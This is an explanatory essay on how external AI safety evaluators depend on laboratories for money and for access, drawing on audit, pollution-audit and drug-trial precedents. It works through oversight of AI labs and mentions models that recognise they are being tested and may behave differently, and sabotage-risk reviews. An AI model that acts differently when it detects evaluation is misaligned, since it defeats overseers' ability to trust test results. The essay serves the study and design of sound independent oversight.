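# Financial dependence and access dependence among external AI safety evaluators

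## The two kinds of dependence and what an evaluator needs from a laboratory

External evaluators are organisations and researchers outside an AI company who test its models for danger or review its safety claims. Most study the work of a few laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An evaluator might test whether a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently once it has worked out that it is in a test. The evaluator needs money for staff and computing, and usually the laboratory's permission to see something that the public cannot. If the money comes from the laboratory, the evaluator has a financial dependence on the company it is judging. If the work would stop without the laboratory's permission, it has an access dependence. The two often occur together, and arguments about "independence"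 tend not to distinguish them, although ending one can leave the other unchanged.

Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" in notes on third-party risk assessment for the forum LessWrong. Fact generation includes testing whether a model has a dangerous ability, while evidence analysis includes judging whether the evidence supports a company's argument that its model is safe. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, because the skills differ, and expects companies to report most of the facts that matter during the riskiest period. If that is right, many evaluators will need a laboratory's documents more than they need its models.

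### Levels of access

The lowest level is the public interface. Anyone with an account can send the model inputs and read its outputs, and if that is all an evaluator can do, it has black-box access. The public version also comes with the company's safeguards in place. When it refuses a request, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked that time, and not much about what the model could do without them. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, has a minimum of open-ended query access and treats access to the model's internals as the ideal, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

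At the next level of access, the laboratory provides the model without its filters, together with its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The chain of thought can show an evaluator that a model gave a good answer for a bad reason, or that it recognised the test. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, received the most capable internal models from each of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with the raw chains of thought.

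With fine-tuning access, the evaluator can train the model further on examples it chooses. For instance, it can train away the model's refusals and then measure what the model is able to do. White-box access, which means access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), also lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal computations. It could suppress any internal representation of being tested, for example, and check whether the model behaves worse. Laboratories guard their weights closely because anyone with a copy has the product.

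The next level of access after the model itself is its training records, which show what data and rewards shaped it and what went wrong during training. An evaluator cannot reliably reconstruct that history by questioning the finished model. The last level is access to internal documents and staff. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models, Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. Evaluators don't need to gain these levels of access in order, so a reviewer can read confidential documents for weeks without having access to the weights.

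In September 2026 company leaders began to promise the upper levels of access as a standing arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to outside evaluators working inside the company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, and asked whether the industry should be regulating itself at all.

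On 29 September President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the signatories had pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, and that a METR team had started work inside Anthropic. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. For now both the September pledge and the Accord are voluntary, so the companies can still withdraw evaluators' access.

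### The withdrawal test

An evaluator is financially dependent on a laboratory if it would lose income or some other material benefit when the laboratory's payments stopped. It is access dependent if it could no longer do its work when the laboratory withdrew permission, even if the payments continued. Both kinds of dependence come in degrees. A firm that earns 2% of its revenue from one laboratory can absorb the loss of that contract more easily than a firm that earns 60%.

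Adan and colleagues apply a similar test when they record who controls the resources behind an evaluation. They count a resource as the evaluator's own if the evaluator controls it for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw it at will. A philanthropic grant therefore counts as the evaluator's own, while free credits from a technology provider count only in part.

Free model usage is in-kind support, a benefit that a company gives in place of money, and it shows why financial dependence and access dependence need to be assessed separately. If the model is on public sale, somebody else could pay for the usage, so the dependence is financial. If the laboratory has not released the model, nobody else can buy the usage, and the evaluator depends on the laboratory's permission. A similar distinction applies to office space and laptops. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment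 and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A donor could easily rent them desks but could not buy them a laptop that opens Anthropic's internal tools.

Consulting work can make an evaluator financially dependent on a laboratory even when the evaluation is free. For example, one of the evaluator's teams might test a laboratory's model at no charge while another sells the laboratory security advice. The laboratory could stop buying the advice if the evaluation offended it.

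Staff equity is clearly a form of dependence, because a damaging report could cut the value of shares that an evaluator's employee owns. The withdrawal test misses it because a company cannot ordinarily take those shares back. The test therefore needs another question: what would the evaluator lose if its findings hurt the company? This question also identifies indirect financial dependence, where an evaluator relies on donors or owners whose wealth depends on the company. Anthropic lists equity separately in its conditions for independence, and also rules out financial or operational dependence. Read strictly, the condition on operational dependence is hard to reconcile with embedding, since a team that works on company laptops in company offices depends on the company for its operations.

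Crossing the two kinds of dependence gives four positions, each with a real occupant.

| | Needs the laboratory's or company's permission | Can work without that permission |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes its money** | Accenture, which Anthropic pays to evaluate it from the inside | Company auditors, who take fees from the firms they check but rely largely on law to see the books |
| **Takes none of its money** | METR, which works inside laboratories without payment from them | The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, when it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights |

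In the Accenture arrangement, the evaluator depends on Anthropic for both funding and access, and Anthropic has been open about the funding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic also conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Researchers who use only the public interface belong near the bottom right of the grid, but not quite in the corner, because a company can ban their accounts.

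### What remains when the fees are gone

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An evaluator has found something damaging and is deciding whether to publish it. Let B be the benefit of publishing, including whatever value the evaluator places on the public knowing. Let F be the value of future fees from the laboratory and A the value of future access, and let p and q be the chances that publication costs the evaluator each of them. It publishes only if

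B > pF + qA

Suppose F is 200 and p is 0.3, while A is 300 and q is 0.25. The expected losses are 60 in fees and 75 in access, so the evaluator publishes only findings worth more than 135. If a foundation takes over the funding and the laboratory pays nothing, the fee term disappears and the threshold falls to 75. The evaluator then publishes findings worth between 75 and 135 as well, but it still withholds a finding worth 70, even though it takes no money from the laboratory.

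The gain could also be smaller than it looks. A laboratory that no longer pays its evaluator can still put pressure on it by restricting access, and may do so more readily once it can't withhold payment. If q rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the access term alone reaches 135 and the reform achieves nothing. Whether laboratories would behave this way is an empirical question.

There is a further difference between the two terms, which I think matters more than the numbers would suggest.

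A conscientious evaluator can dismiss lost fees as its own problem, but lost access is harder to dismiss because the evaluator needs access to find the next fault. Even people who don't care about money are therefore tempted to stay quiet. A reader replying to Buck's notes compared this to the position of someone whose sibling confides in them but would stop if they ever told their parents. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning but said that Redwood mostly escapes it, since losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat", which corresponds to a small A in the illustration.

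Access also limits what an evaluator can know and what it can prove. Suppose a model has ten serious faults and the evaluator's access lets it find six. The laboratory has a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the report before publication, and after it uses that right the evaluator can publish evidence for only three. Even if the evaluator is not influenced by fees or the prospect of future access, the public can check only those three faults and must take the evaluator's word for the other three it found. The remaining four are still unknown to anyone outside the laboratory. Extra funding helps with those four only if the evaluator missed them because it lacked staff or computing power.

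Buck calls the middle group "evidence-laundering", without the term's usual negative sense. In this group, the assessor draws a public conclusion from private facts that its report leaves out. This is useful because a laboratory will show more to an assessor who keeps its commercial secrets. But readers then have to rely on the assessor's word, and they have less reason to do so if the laboratory is paying. METR partly addresses this by stating in its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust that statement, but it tells them what they are taking on trust.

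### The argument from a single supplier

The case for thinking access harder to replace than money goes like this:

1. Beyond what the public interface can reveal, evaluating a closed model requires things that only its developer controls, such as the weights, the training records and the staff.
2. Another laboratory's model is no substitute, because the question is whether this model is safe.
3. A foundation's or a government's money buys the same staff and computing as the laboratory's money.
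4. Many parties could provide that money.
5. So an evaluator that loses a laboratory's funding can look for a replacement, while an evaluator that loses its permission has nowhere else to go.

The second and third premises seem secure. The first fails for models with downloadable weights, and it matters less for questions that black-box tests can answer. The fourth is weaker, because Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, and few donors could match that.

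Depending on a single supplier is also a problem only if the supplier is free to refuse. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) centers on the complaint that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Bank supervisors, which Amodei had offered as a precedent for embedded evaluators, do not get their authority from the banks they supervise. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access pledged in September as permanent, but that permanence rests on Anthropic's word. A statute requiring access would remove Anthropic's freedom to refuse without creating a second supplier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five proposed elements of AI legislation.

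Adan and colleagues offer some evidence that control over resources affects an evaluator's independence. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, along with the roles of ten national and regional institutes in three joint testing exercises. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them were never more than partly independent. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, for example, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. The finding follows partly from the researchers' definitions, since they count the ability to continue without a provider's approval as part of independence. They also group funding with model access, so their cases cannot show which of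 the two is harder to replace.

Competition among laboratories only partly answers the single-supplier argument. An evaluator that one laboratory shuts out can work with its rivals, which may welcome the comparison, so the evaluator will probably survive. But nothing METR learns from Google will reveal what is wrong with a model at OpenAI. Competition might even weaken evaluations, if laboratories choose the most lenient assessor.

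The better objection is that a laboratory that has publicly promised access would look guilty if it threw out an evaluator after a bad report. There is some evidence that laboratories tolerate criticism. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material from Anthropic and found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic later gave METR employee-like access, in October. In the terms of the illustration, q was evidently well below 1 for that finding. But one case cannot show how low q is for worse findings, and telling a company that its argument is inadequate harms it less than telling its customers that a model is dangerous.

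Reputation also protects only against withdrawals that people notice. A laboratory can withdraw less visibly by answering questions slowly, narrowing the next project or not proposing one. Assessors could discourage this by marking down companies that withhold information. According to Buck, AI Lab Watch, a project that rated the companies' safety practices, initially scored Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind staff then found the ratings less credible. Scoring companies on a best guess about their practices avoids that complaint, but it rewards companies with something to hide for disclosing little.

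### Grading independence on several axes

Some recent work grades auditors' independence instead of classing them as either "independent" or "not independent". *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) scores audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three axes. Principal independence concerns who controls the auditor. Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and a separate organisation that takes money from the audited company scores 2. A score of 3 requires that somebody else appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable access rights. Evidence independence depends on who could have altered the records without detection. Substrate independence depends on whether the auditor's AI tools share components, such as the underlying model, with the system under audit.

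The principal axis puts money and permission on one scale, which makes METR's position at Anthropic hard to grade. METR takes no payment from the company, so it ranks above a 2, but it has no enforceable right to be there, so it falls short of a 3. How much an auditor can see does not affect the grade.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An embedded team might score 2 on principal independence and 3 on substrate, but only 1 on evidence because it works from logs that the laboratory controls. Public funding and a legal right of access would raise the first score to 3 but leave the overall grade at 1. Even authentic records may cover only part of what happened, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also ask auditors to declare whether each important observation was complete, what population it came from and what it excluded.

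The substrate axis captures a problem that the withdrawal test cannot. An evaluator that uses a laboratory's model to search that laboratory's records may miss the same things the model misses, and the harm comes from having the tool, not from losing it. If the misses of n auditors have a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

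The framework that Adan and colleagues propose, PAAI (Power, Access, Adequacy, Independence), divides control differently. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. Infrastructure authority is control over computing, data, funding and model access. An evaluator that designs its own tests but needs others' resources to run them is in "dependent innovation", which fairly describes many external evaluators at laboratories. Because infrastructure authority includes both funding and model access, the framework distinguishes METR from Accenture less precisely than the grid does. It is more precise about control over design, since an evaluator could have secure funding and a legal right to see everything and still spend its time running tests that somebody else chose.

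## Company and pollution auditors, paid by those they check

A company auditor is paid by the firm whose accounts it checks, but the firm has little power to keep the auditor away from the books. Auditing can therefore show the effects of financial dependence when access is fairly secure. Much of this section concerns two cases. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved accounts that hid large losses. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

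### The right to see the books

In the UK, Part 16 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires an audit of a company's annual accounts unless the company is exempt, as many small or dormant companies are. Section 499, *Auditor's general right to information* (2015), gives the auditor access "at all times" to the company's books, accounts and vouchers. The auditor can also demand explanations from any officer or employee, from anyone who holds the records, and from UK subsidiaries and their auditors. If a subsidiary is abroad, the auditor can require the parent company to get the information.

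Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor commits a crime. Prosecutors generally cannot use a person's answers against them, except in a case about lying to the auditor. The main exception to the auditor's right is legal privilege, which protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers. AI evaluators have to negotiate for most of what this section of the Act gives auditors.

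The right to see a company's books belongs to whoever holds the post of auditor, and the company's shareholders fill that post, usually on the directors' advice. A company that dislikes its auditor can look for another, even though it can't deny the current one access to the books.

### When a company withholds evidence

Auditors call a restriction on what they could examine a scope limitation. The UK's rules on the subject are in the Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705 (Revised June 2016)* (2016). If managers impose a limitation after the audit has begun, and it looks serious enough to affect the opinion, the auditor has to go through these steps:

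1. Ask the managers to remove the limitation.
2. If they refuse, tell the board and look for some other way to get the evidence.
3. If there is no other way, judge what the missing evidence could be hiding. If the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, qualify the opinion.
4. If the possible errors are both material and pervasive, resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

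Suppose managers won't let the auditor count the stock in one warehouse. The auditor could give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of whatever the count might have shown. If the managers also withheld the bank records, the possible errors could affect the accounts as a whole, and the auditor would have to resign or issue a disclaimer, which gives no opinion. The report would then have to state that the audit firm "was engaged to audit" the accounts, because the firm can't claim to have audited them. The auditor also couldn't approve a single statement, such as the balance sheet, in the same report.

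American rules are more explicit about limits imposed by the client. Under *AS 3105* (2017), a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client's restrictions significantly limit the audit. An auditor may not write that the accounts are fair "except for the limitation on our audit", because readers would learn about the restriction but not what might be wrong with the accounts. The auditor must also describe the scope of the audit in its own report, and a note in the company's accounts is not enough. A laboratory would break the equivalent of this rule if it used its redaction right to remove an evaluator's account of what the evaluator was not shown.

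The PCAOB distinguishes a restricted audit from a narrow one. An auditor hired to report only on a company's balance sheet has no scope limitation if it can see everything relevant to the balance sheet. The same distinction would be useful for AI evaluations. An evaluator that agrees to test only a model's hacking ability has a narrow job. If the laboratory then refuses to provide a version of the model without safeguards, the evaluator has a scope limitation.

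The Financial Reporting Council requires an auditor to tell the board, before resigning, about any misstatements it has found that would have changed its opinion, and UK law places further duties on an auditor that leaves office, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. An auditor that has nearly finished may prefer to complete what it can, disclaim an opinion and explain why, rather than resign. These rules are also stable. IAASA, Ireland's audit regulator, defined "pervasive" in its *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) in the same words that the UK standard had used ten years earlier.

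The procedure discourages secrecy because lenders and investors can see when an auditor's opinion is missing or qualified. But the auditor decides whether a limitation or error is serious enough to mention, and one who badly wants to keep the client can decide that it isn't.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron. Enron moved debts and losses into partnerships that it left off its balance sheet. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed some of these partnerships, known as LJM, and so had an interest on both sides of their deals with Enron. According to the chair of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, more than 4,000 employees lost their jobs and investors lost $70 billion when Enron collapsed.

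Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services, according to Shortform's *Arthur Andersen*. A figure of $100 million a year in consulting fees also circulated at the time, including in the magazine *CFO*. It seems to have come from a discussion among Andersen's partners, who said Enron's total fees might one day reach that amount.

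Even $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole would have passed the withdrawal test fairly easily. But the Houston partners who ran the Enron account had more to lose. According to Shortform, Andersen promoted staff who increased the fees from Enron, and Enron hired dozens of Andersen's accountants. So an evaluator with many clients can still leave the decision about one client to people whose careers depend on that client.

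Enron's auditor, Andersen, knew a good deal about the company's accounting risks. It presented lists of "high priority" financial reporting risks to Enron's audit committee in May 1999 and May 2000, according to exhibits from a 2002 hearing of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. An email about the meeting, reported by CNN Money (2002), covered the LJM deals, their importance to Enron's income, the amounts off the books and Fastow's conflict of interest. The partners described some of Enron's earnings as "intelligent gambling". Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, later said that everyone involved had understood the risks and "decided we should go forth".

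Later that month Andersen signed an unqualified opinion on Enron's accounts for 2000, as it had for each of the three years before. In November 2001 Enron withdrew all four years of accounts and restated them, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

One of the errors shows how much discretion an auditor has. Enron counted $172 million as an asset on its 2000 balance sheet when it should have subtracted the amount from shareholders' equity. Berardino told Congress that this was about 1.5% of equity and too small for the audit to pick up. Enron then treated several similar deals the same way in early 2001, and the error grew to about $1 billion.

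Fees may not explain everything that Andersen missed. Berardino accepted that an error of judgment by his firm accounted for about a fifth of the restatement of Enron's profits. Most of the rest concerned a partnership called Chewco, about which he said Enron had withheld critical information. If he was right, Chewco was a failure of access, even though Andersen's staff worked inside Enron all year round. However, three Enron directors, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), concluded in *Report of Investigation* that Andersen had not met its professional responsibilities. Andersen dismissed their report as a self-review that shifted the blame away from Enron's leaders (Accountancy Age, *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, 2002). Both sides had an obvious interest in their version.

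Andersen also had a reputation worth billions of dollars a year to lose, but that did not make its auditors careful with Enron, a client worth $52 million. Its staff destroyed Enron documents as federal regulators began to investigate, and in January 2002 the firm fired its lead Enron auditor, David Duncan, for overseeing the destruction. Enron dismissed Andersen within days. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice that June, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business. The case is a reason to doubt that reputation alone will keep AI evaluators honest.

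### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates and fines auditors, and inspects a sample of past audits. The Act also barred auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, internal auditing and several kinds of consulting. It moved the hiring and supervision of the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, required the lead partner on each audit to step down after five years, and banned managers from misleading the auditor.

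The audited company still pays its auditor. In Enron's case, the Act would have removed much of the $27 million for other services but left the $25 million for the audit. Independent directors are better clients than the finance chief whose deals are in question, but they sit on the same company's board. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change their auditor periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, the researchers knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

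The Enron case can't show whether different incentives would have changed Andersen's opinion, because there is no comparison case in which Enron didn't pay its auditor. Credit ratings offer a closer comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia (2011) on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. This suggests that the source of payment affected the ratings, although the agencies may have differed in other ways too. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues were able to assign the incentives at random.

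### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court set up India's first system of third-party pollution audits in 1996, after farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The most polluting plants used engineering colleges, while those in the next class, which the experiment covered, used private firms.

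The system had serious safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip a dishonest auditor of its certificate. But nobody trusted the reports. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors could not have been taking all the measurements they reported. The former SEC chairmen wanted compulsory rotation for company auditors too, but in Gujarat it wasn't enough by itself, perhaps because an auditor known for leniency could always find another plant.

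The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 into a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
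- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so that the average stayed at 45,000.

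Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of plants in the old system. These did not affect any auditor's pay, and the regulator never saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare auditors' reports with an independent measurement under both ways of paying, which the Enron investigators never could.

The old system was largely corrupt. The legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low that they would look suspicious.

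| Late in the second year | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor and a pool paid |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks put at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants, but auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just under the limit.

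About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this fall as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

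The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. Those were the plants that mainly risked severe penalties from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power or water in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

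### What the experiment isolates

The court's order required both groups of plants to let their auditors in. Under both systems, auditors made three visits, measured the same pollutants and arranged their dates in advance. Since the auditors had the same access under both systems, the improvement in their reports must have come from changes in their incentives and resources.

The same audit firms reported differently under the new system, so it did not simply attract better auditors. Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at assigned plants. Presumably the same staff with the same equipment told the truth more often when the plant couldn't drop them for it. In the earlier illustration,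 this corresponds to the fee term pF falling to roughly zero. Comparing each firm's readings directly with the back-checks gives weaker evidence. The estimate is in the same direction, but the sample is small and the result is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The claim that access stayed constant needs two qualifications. Auditors could see no more than before, but the regulator's side could, because the colleges arrived unannounced to check the auditors' work. The new fee also covered the cost of the measurements, so some auditors may have improved because they could afford to do the job. Money alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers estimate that an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have spent about 26,000 rupees more to do them properly, while the new system paid only about 21,000 more. An auditor whom nobody checked would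 therefore still have made more money by inventing numbers.

The experiment also can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the new system received random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. With 473 plants the researchers did not have the numbers to test each part separately. They argue that the parts need one another anyway:

- Higher pay without checks can end up in the auditor's pocket, or go back to the plant as a discount.
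- Checks without random assignment leave auditors with a reason to be lenient, because plants will go on choosing lenient auditors.
- Random assignment at a low fee leaves auditors unable to pay for the work.

There is some non-experimental evidence on individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, exactly when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. At plants in the old system, auditors became more accurate after a surprise back-check on one of their clients. Both findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy helped. Neither shows what central payment would have achieved alone, which is what people who want to pool funding for AI evaluators would most like to know.

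### Half of each package

Gujarat's Pollution Control Board approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, and began using them only in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant, and industries pay a fixed cost. But the back-checks did not continue. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves instead of sending anyone to measure again. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests that limited resources and the influence of existing auditors could both have contributed.

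In the United States, Sarbanes-Oxley added inspections of auditors' work but still let companies choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat stopped companies from choosing their auditors and fixed the fee, without adding inspections. If Duflo and colleagues are right that the parts of the package in their experiment depend on one another, both reforms are noticeably weaker than the full package, though nobody seems to have tested how much weaker.

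India has since written random assignment into national law. The Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require it for audits by registered environment auditors and leave the fees to later guidelines. An auditor working on an assignment from a government body may enter the premises, take samples and see any relevant document. That clause does not mention audits that a company commissions for itself, which the Rules also allow. The Rules treat unauthorised disclosure of confidential information about a project as misconduct, so auditors may be able to tell the public little of what they see. In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, critics argue that gaps in transparency and in who holds authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

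### How far the comparison carries to AI

The back-checks worked because pollution auditors have a settled standard to check against. A second team could measure the dust from the same chimney with the same method and compare the result with a limit of 150 milligrams. Company auditors have less certainty, but they do have accounting standards for recording an asset and rules on what opinion to give when evidence is missing.

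Some of AI evaluators' work could be back-checked by having a second team run the same test on the same version of a model, with the same settings, and compare the scores. But the conclusions that matter most are judgments, such as whether a laboratory has shown that the risk of sabotage is very low, and two honest evaluators could reach different answers from the same documents. A bonus for matching the second opinion might then reward evaluators for guessing what their colleagues will think. Without an agreed right answer, it is also much harder to catch a biased evaluator. Researchers studying pollution auditors in Gujarat could put the rate of false compliance reports at 29%, but nobody could calculate the same figure for AI evaluations today.

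Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had settled accounting rules to apply and still approved the company's partnerships, which suggests that standards help less than one might hope once a client's lawyers and accountants design deals around them. Still, a standard is one of the few things an evaluator can point to when a paying client pushes back, so the lack of standards in AI seems to me a reason to worry more about who pays.

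Random assignment would also be harder to use for AI evaluation, because very few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, while Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could do much the same work. Duflo and colleagues expected this sort of problem in complicated fields. They suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's books. An evaluator that has spent months learning a laboratory's internal systems is in a similar position.

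The rules on scope limitations look easier for AI evaluators to borrow. They require a company auditor to qualify or withhold its opinion when important evidence is missing, whatever its client would prefer. The rules depend on a shared idea of how much evidence is enough, which AI evaluators have yet to develop. But an evaluator doesn't need an accounting standard to list what it asked for, what the laboratory refused and which of its conclusions might change as a result, and METR already discloses some limits on its access. AI evaluators are not obliged to disclose these gaps, so they can usually choose how prominently to mention them.

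Timing is another problem in both fields. Plants knew when the auditor was coming, and Duflo and colleagues point out that the plants could have run their pollution controls harder that day. Unannounced back-checks were a partial safeguard. A model that can recognise a test poses a similar problem, but testing it without warning wouldn't be enough, because the model may recognise the test from its content. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would probably be a better check, but they belong to the laboratory.

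## Drug trials, where the sponsor holds the money and the data

A firm pays its auditor but must give the auditor access to its books. A drug company that sponsors a clinical trial usually pays the researchers, keeps the data and has a say in what they publish. When such a trial misleads doctors, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the payment or the sponsor's control over data and publication. Disputes over the thyroid treatment Synthroid and the flu treatment Tamiflu come closest to separating the two causes.

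### How a company's trial runs

The company typically designs the trial and writes the protocol, the plan that sets which patients can join, what the drug is compared with and which outcomes count. It then contracts academic doctors to recruit and look after the patients (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*). The doctors need journal papers for their careers, while the company wants regulatory approval and, later, sales.

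About nine in ten of the trials that Kasenda and colleagues studied ran at more than one centre. Doctors at each hospital have their own patients' records, but usually only the sponsor has everyone's. The sponsor writes up the whole trial in a clinical study report, which can run to thousands of pages, and submits it to regulators. Most doctors see only the journal paper, if one is published.

The company often helps write that paper too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. In 329 of them, at least one author worked for industry or was otherwise affiliated with it. Only industry analysts handled the statistics in 123 of the trials, and the data were available to others for just five.

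An academic in a trial like this depends on the company for both funding and access. If the company withdrew, the academic would lose the funding and, in most cases, any chance of seeing the full results.

### Sponsorship and favourable results

Cochrane is an international network of researchers that reviews medical evidence. Its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, brought together 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other sponsors. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

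Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 in 100 company-sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether the two groups differed.

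Cochrane found no sign that companies run worse trials. Company-sponsored studies did as well as others at randomising patients, keeping track of them and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there was an industry bias that the standard checks of study quality could not explain.

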